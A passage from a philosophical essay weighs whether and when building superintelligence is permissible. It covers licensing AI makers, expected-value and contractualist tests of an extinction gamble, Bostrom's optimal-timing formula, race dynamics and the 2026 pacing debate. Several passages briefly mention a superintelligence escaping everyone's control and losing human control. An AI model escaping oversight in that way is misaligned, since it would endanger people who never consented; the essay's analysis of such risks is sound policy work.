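The weak point in Bryson's argument is how much it leaves to society to decide. She uses "moral patient" for anything whose well-being a society holds itself responsible for preserving. Slaveholding societies accepted little responsibility for the well-being of enslaved people, but those people's interests still mattered. If a machine could suffer, its suffering would also matter, whatever society had decided. Bryson's advice not to build such machines would still be good, but engineers could follow it only if they knew which machines can suffer.

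### Whether unfit makers may create

If the first premise is right about how bad humans are, perhaps they are unfit to create new minds at all. The closest debate is about parents. LaFollette (1980) argued in *Licensing Parents* that the state should require all parents to have a licence.

LaFollette starts from activities that already require a license, such as driving. Society licenses drivers because driving can harm other people, doing it safely takes competence, and there is a moderately reliable way to test that competence. He thinks raising children meets the same conditions. He notes that states already screen people who want to adopt, and he suspects that many people object to screening biological parents because they believe parents own their children. LaFollette (2010), *Licensing parents revisited*, compares the relationship between parents and children to the one between professionals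 and the people they serve.

Jenkins (2014), in an essay also called *Licensing Parents*, argues that people who abuse or severely neglect their children forfeit the right to raise them, and that it is plausible that the state may step in before such harm happens if there is good reason to expect it.

Licensing parents is controversial partly because being refused a licence would be painful. A refusal might deny a couple one of the things they most want, and enforcing it could mean taking away their newborn baby. A company that couldn't get a licence to train a model would lose money, and patients might wait longer for a cure, but nobody would have a child taken away. So people who think LaFollette's proposal to license parents is outrageous could consistently support a licence for makers of powerful AI.

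With AI, however, the check would sometimes have to come before anyone created the system. LaFollette's proposal is mainly about who may raise a child, and another family can look after a child whose parents are unfit. A regulator could perhaps move a mistreated machine to a better owner too. But it could not take a superintelligence away from a careless company once the system had escaped everyone's control, or undo years of suffering that a machine had gone through in an afternoon.

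The crimes of Genghis Khan are weak evidence about whether a particular laboratory is fit to train a model. The laboratory's own conduct is better evidence, such as whether it has ever hidden faults or taken months to report an incident. A defender of AI can therefore reject the claim that humanity as a whole is unfit to create it, but only by judging makers one at a time. A laboratory judged this way can't excuse its own faults by pointing to humanity's crimes.

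Human examiners could spot unfit applicants without being morally better than them, just as the ordinary people who work at adoption agencies can notice a dangerous home without being perfect parents. It also helps that an examiner doesn't profit when the applicant passes.

The reliable test is the hardest of LaFollette's conditions to meet. An inspector could check whether a company protects its models from theft, reports accidents promptly and listens to employees who raise concerns, but cannot yet check whether the company could control a superintelligence or would notice that a machine was suffering. A licence to build a superintelligence or a machine that might suffer would certify very little, so a cautious government might refuse every applicant for now, as it would refuse a new drug that nobody knows how to test.

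## What decides whether developing AI is permissible

A careful company with a good moral record would still endanger billions of people if it built a superintelligence, and almost none of them have agreed to the risk. Philosophers disagree about when anyone may impose such a risk, and their main tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same project.

### One gamble and three tests

Suppose a company can finish a powerful AI this year. There is a 1% chance that the AI kills everyone within days. Otherwise it leads to treatments that give half the world's people ten extra years of healthy life and do nothing for the rest. Without the AI, people have 40 years left on average. These figures are invented, and nobody could know the real ones so exactly.

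The expected-value test multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. If the AI works, people have 45 years left on average, so a 99% chance of that is worth 44.55 years. That is more than 40, so under this test the company may go ahead, as it could at any risk below about 11%.

The contractualist test comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists weigh people's objections one at a time, so small gains to billions can't add up to outweigh one person's large loss. A farmer who would get no treatment, for example, would lose 1% of his 40 years from the gamble, or about five months of expected life, and gain nothing. But someone in the luckier half would lose 9.5 expected years under a ban, and so has a stronger objection than the farmer.

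The farmer can still reject a principle that lets the company ignore him if another principle would be better for him without burdening anyone else too much. For example, that principle might require the company to share the treatments. If sharing gave everyone five extra years, each person, including the farmer, would gain about four and a half expected years.

Contractualists also disagree about which losses to compare. The calculation above uses each person's prospects before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out. If we compare actual losses instead, a farmer killed by the AI loses 40 years of life while nobody gains more than ten, so he could veto the project. But planes occasionally crash into houses, and the people killed there lose more than any passenger gains from a flight. Comparing actual losses would rule out air travel, which is one reason Johann Frick and some other contractualists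 compare prospects.

The rights-based test forbids the company to violate people's rights, even for a large total benefit. Those rights can't rule out every risk, or nobody could drive. But drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone benefits from roads, whereas the farmer doesn't endanger the company and gets nothing from it. Some risks are also small enough to ignore. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggests that an industrial site should expose a member of the public to a risk of death of no more than one in 10,000 a year. The gamble's 1% risk is a hundred times higher. A patient may accept a 1% risk from an operation, but she gives her consent first.

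Past massacres change none of these results, since they don't alter how long the farmer can expect to live or what he has agreed to. But humanity's record is evidence about whether he would ever get the treatment. Effective HIV drugs reached rich countries in 1996, and a decade later most Africans who needed them still didn't have them. If the company promises to share the treatment, the farmer has reason to doubt the promise, which strengthens his objection.

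### What waiting costs

The best case for taking the gamble is that people will also die if we refuse it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

He supposes that people have 40 years left on average and that a superintelligence could stop ageing. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching it now with a risk *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

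(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. Even if the AI added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

But people can also launch it later, after more safety research. Waiting pays as long as another year of research prevents more expected deaths than another year of ordinary mortality causes. Bostrom's formula for the best wait, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

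Here *p* is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best wait is zero. It produces these waits:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
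| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk is 50% and research is barely reducing it, people should launch at once because they would gain too little by waiting. Bostrom also expects research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, since they can then study that system directly. So he favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing briefly, often for months or a few years.

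One of Bostrom's simplifications favours launching sooner. He assumes that people have a one in 40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year, which gives them an average of 40 more years but makes far too many of them die early. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the 8.2 billion alive and less than a third of the rate he assumes. With the real rate in the formula, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about eleven years, or nearer ten if we allow for the rate rising as the same people age. A 1% risk would still justify launching almost at once.

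An average also doesn't show who is harmed. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the share of people who die rather than the chance that everyone does. An AI certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each would then raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, but almost anyone could reasonably reject it.

Bostrom says his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any policy, and he warns in the preface to the online version that it leaves out other important factors. One commenter expects people to quote the paper as support for acceleration anyway, although it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. The reply is that a view centred on existing people may be one part of a more plausible theory.

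In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the acceleration he sees in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom thinks older people generally have more to gain from an early launch, but allows that they may disagree about how risky it is or care about their grandchildren.

The main reply to Bostrom is that extinction leaves no one to try again. Deaths during a delay are also permanent, but the survivors can still launch the AI later, perhaps with a test that nobody had thought of before. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk from AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he warns that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept a higher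 risk.

Suppose those other dangers carry a 0.04% chance of extinction each year, and a successful AI would end them. Suppose also that the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, which research reduces by a tenth each year. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, the best wait is about nine years. Under Bostrom's formula it is zero, because the formula also includes the people who die of old age during the wait. Humanity's record is useful evidence because past wars help us estimate the yearly risk from those other dangers.

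A delay could become irreversible too. Bostrom worries that the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer, so that a two-year pause turns into a permanent ban. It would be better to address this risk by writing an end date into the pause, or a test that would end it, than by skipping the pause.

### Later, narrower or never

Building only narrow systems might avoid much of this conflict. A program that designs drugs could save some of the 170,000 without being able to run a government. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could come from specialised AI, and that waiting would then do much less harm. He says it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years.

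Narrow systems are not automatically safe. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control because of systems far below superintelligence, even if no machine gains it. Suppose supermarkets rely on a program to order food, and a faulty sensor reports full shelves for a week. People can't buy bread, even though the program has no goals of its own. Staff could fix that fault within days, though, which makes it very different from a takeover.

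The last option is not to build superintelligence at all. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed a statement calling for a ban on it. The statement would allow the ban to end once there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it, so the signatories are in effect asking for a delay. The requirement of public support comes closer to asking the farmer than anything in Bostrom's formula does.

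Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could go wrong. Countries might cheat, work might move to the military, or governments might build a police state to enforce the ban. Humanity's record makes all of these believable. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. But the same record should also make us doubt that people would launch a superintelligence carefully, so we should weigh it against both options.

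### If we don't build it, someone else will

A company that accepts all this may say that its own restraint would achieve nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He separated it from the claim that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. Against that claim, he described a hundred bandits who each take one bean from every villager's bowl, leaving the villagers hungry. The case is much like Parfit's torturers.

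Glover took more seriously the claim that someone else would do the job anyway. If that is true and we judge acts only by their consequences, taking the job may do no extra harm. But he thought people who say this often overlook side effects. When a famous researcher joins a laboratory, for example, others find it easier to join, and her colleagues find it harder to object.

Bernard Williams had already described a case that tests this view. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job researching chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more eager chemist will take it and push the research faster. A utilitarian would tell George to accept, but Williams doubted that this was the right answer because it ignores George's integrity. Glover worried about the opposite mistake, in which someone avoids doing wrong himself and other people suffer as a result.

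Some AI companies are in George's position, since they say that if careful developers left, reckless ones would lead. They are claiming to make things better, so they need evidence. Just as George has to work more slowly than the keener chemist would have, a careful company has to make the whole industry safer than it would be without it. It can't do that if its rivals speed up to keep pace.

The defence has another problem when everyone uses it. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, yet together they killed him. As with the torturers, Parfit says that each acts wrongly because they act together. The same can be true of companies that each say the other would carry on.

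Suppose two companies can each rush or take an extra year. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, in two made-up situations.

| | Each company adds danger | One company is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 1% | 1% |
| One rushes | 3% | 5% |
| Both rush | 5% | 5% |

In the middle column, a company that rushes adds two percentage points to the risk whatever its rival does, an expected loss of 164 million lives. The race gives it a motive to rush but doesn't reduce the harm it adds. In the last column, a company whose rival is certain to rush adds nothing by joining in. But if both would stop under an agreement, the race only divides the blame between them, because together they add four points they could have avoided. A race lowers the harm a company adds only if the rival would go ahead whatever anyone did or offered.

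A company that says rivals would replace it may also be helping those rivals keep up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. They learn from American models by copying their outputs and using methods the Americans have already shown to work. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that if a leading company stopped, some of its competitors would slow down too.

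### The 2026 debate about pacing

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and two of his Anthropic co-founders signed the letter. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that the number of signatories soon reached 1,224 and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

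The letter mostly relies on the argument from irreversibility. It says that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). It asks for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate halt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing was in everyone's interest. This is close to a contractualist reason, though most of the people affected had no part in the discussion.

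Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories also acknowledged that any laboratory would lose too much by slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both compete than if they both cooperate. This resembles the middle column of the table. A company that describes its position this way can say that restraint would put it at a disadvantage, but not that its racing makes no difference.

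The government's position was less clear. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the industry seemed half-paused without any formal agreement. The White House planned to vet frontier models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry body to test them. Vetting a model before release protects customers, but it doesn't stop a company from training a more dangerous one and using it internally.

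Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' concern that a slowdown could benefit the companies asking for it, by entrenching the largest laboratories just as smaller ones were trying to catch up. A contractualist should take this objection seriously because it concerns fairness. It supports rules that are strictest for the leading companies, but it doesn't show that smaller companies may impose a risk that larger ones may not.

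In late November, thezvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had published figures on how well its models predict text. He asked other developers to do the same and proposed using the figures to pace AI development. He also noted that senators were calling for action on AI. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to the need for stronger safeguards and said no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continued. He also called for a federal law requiring companies to assess the risks before each new training run and allowing a regulator to ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits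 on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

About 7.1 million people die in six weeks. Even if Anthropic's delay put off a cure for ageing by the full six weeks, and the cure would have saved all of them, reducing the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more lives than the delay lost. Nobody can measure a change that small. But the delay shows that a leading company can slow down for a while without waiting for its rivals. Amodei's call for a law suggests that he doesn't expect all of them to follow voluntarily. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier, so it could afford a six-week delay more easily than most companies.

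None of these reasons is that humans have already done worse. The closest argument is in an essay Amodei published in January, which treats human failings as a reason for caution. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his prediction of a "turbulent and inevitable" transition that "will test who we are as a species". In a passage that Quartz also quotes, he doubts that our social, political and technological systems are mature enough to handle so much power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If governments are that slow, developers have a reason to give them more time. However, calling the transition "inevitable" returns to the claim that someone else will build AI anyway, and companies that can delay the transition by six weeks have at least some control over it.

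### Dignity without merit

Pope Leo XIV also treats the future of AI as a choice in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*. *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, a Hastings Center essay by the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick, discusses the encyclical. The Pope holds that AI is not inherently evil but can't be morally neutral. He wants regulation that upholds justice, and more open forms of intellectual property so that a few very rich people don't control the technology.

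Kaebnick expects enthusiasts in Silicon Valley to reply that AI is coming anyway and that people should celebrate it. He answers that these are separate claims, because if nobody can stop AI, the sensible response might be to flee. Something also doesn't become good because an AI chooses it.

The encyclical's subtitle is about safeguarding the human person, and in Catholic teaching people have dignity because God created them in his image, not because they behave well. The Church teaches that everyone is a sinner. Yet when Pope Francis revised its catechism in 2018 to reject the death penalty, the new text said that people keep their dignity even after very serious crimes. If a murderer keeps his dignity, the farmer doesn't lose his because other humans traded slaves. Proving the first premise of the bad-record argument therefore would not weaken the encyclical's case for limits.

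People who don't believe in God can hold a similar view by grounding dignity in the capacity for moral choice, as Kant did. But recognizing people's dignity isn't enough to decide how large a risk is too large. The patients who will die during a delay have dignity too, and a Catholic hospital may offer them dangerous surgery if they agree to it. Someone who accepts the Pope's reasons for limiting AI still has to decide what a company owes to people who might die waiting for a cure, and to people who never agreed to the risk.
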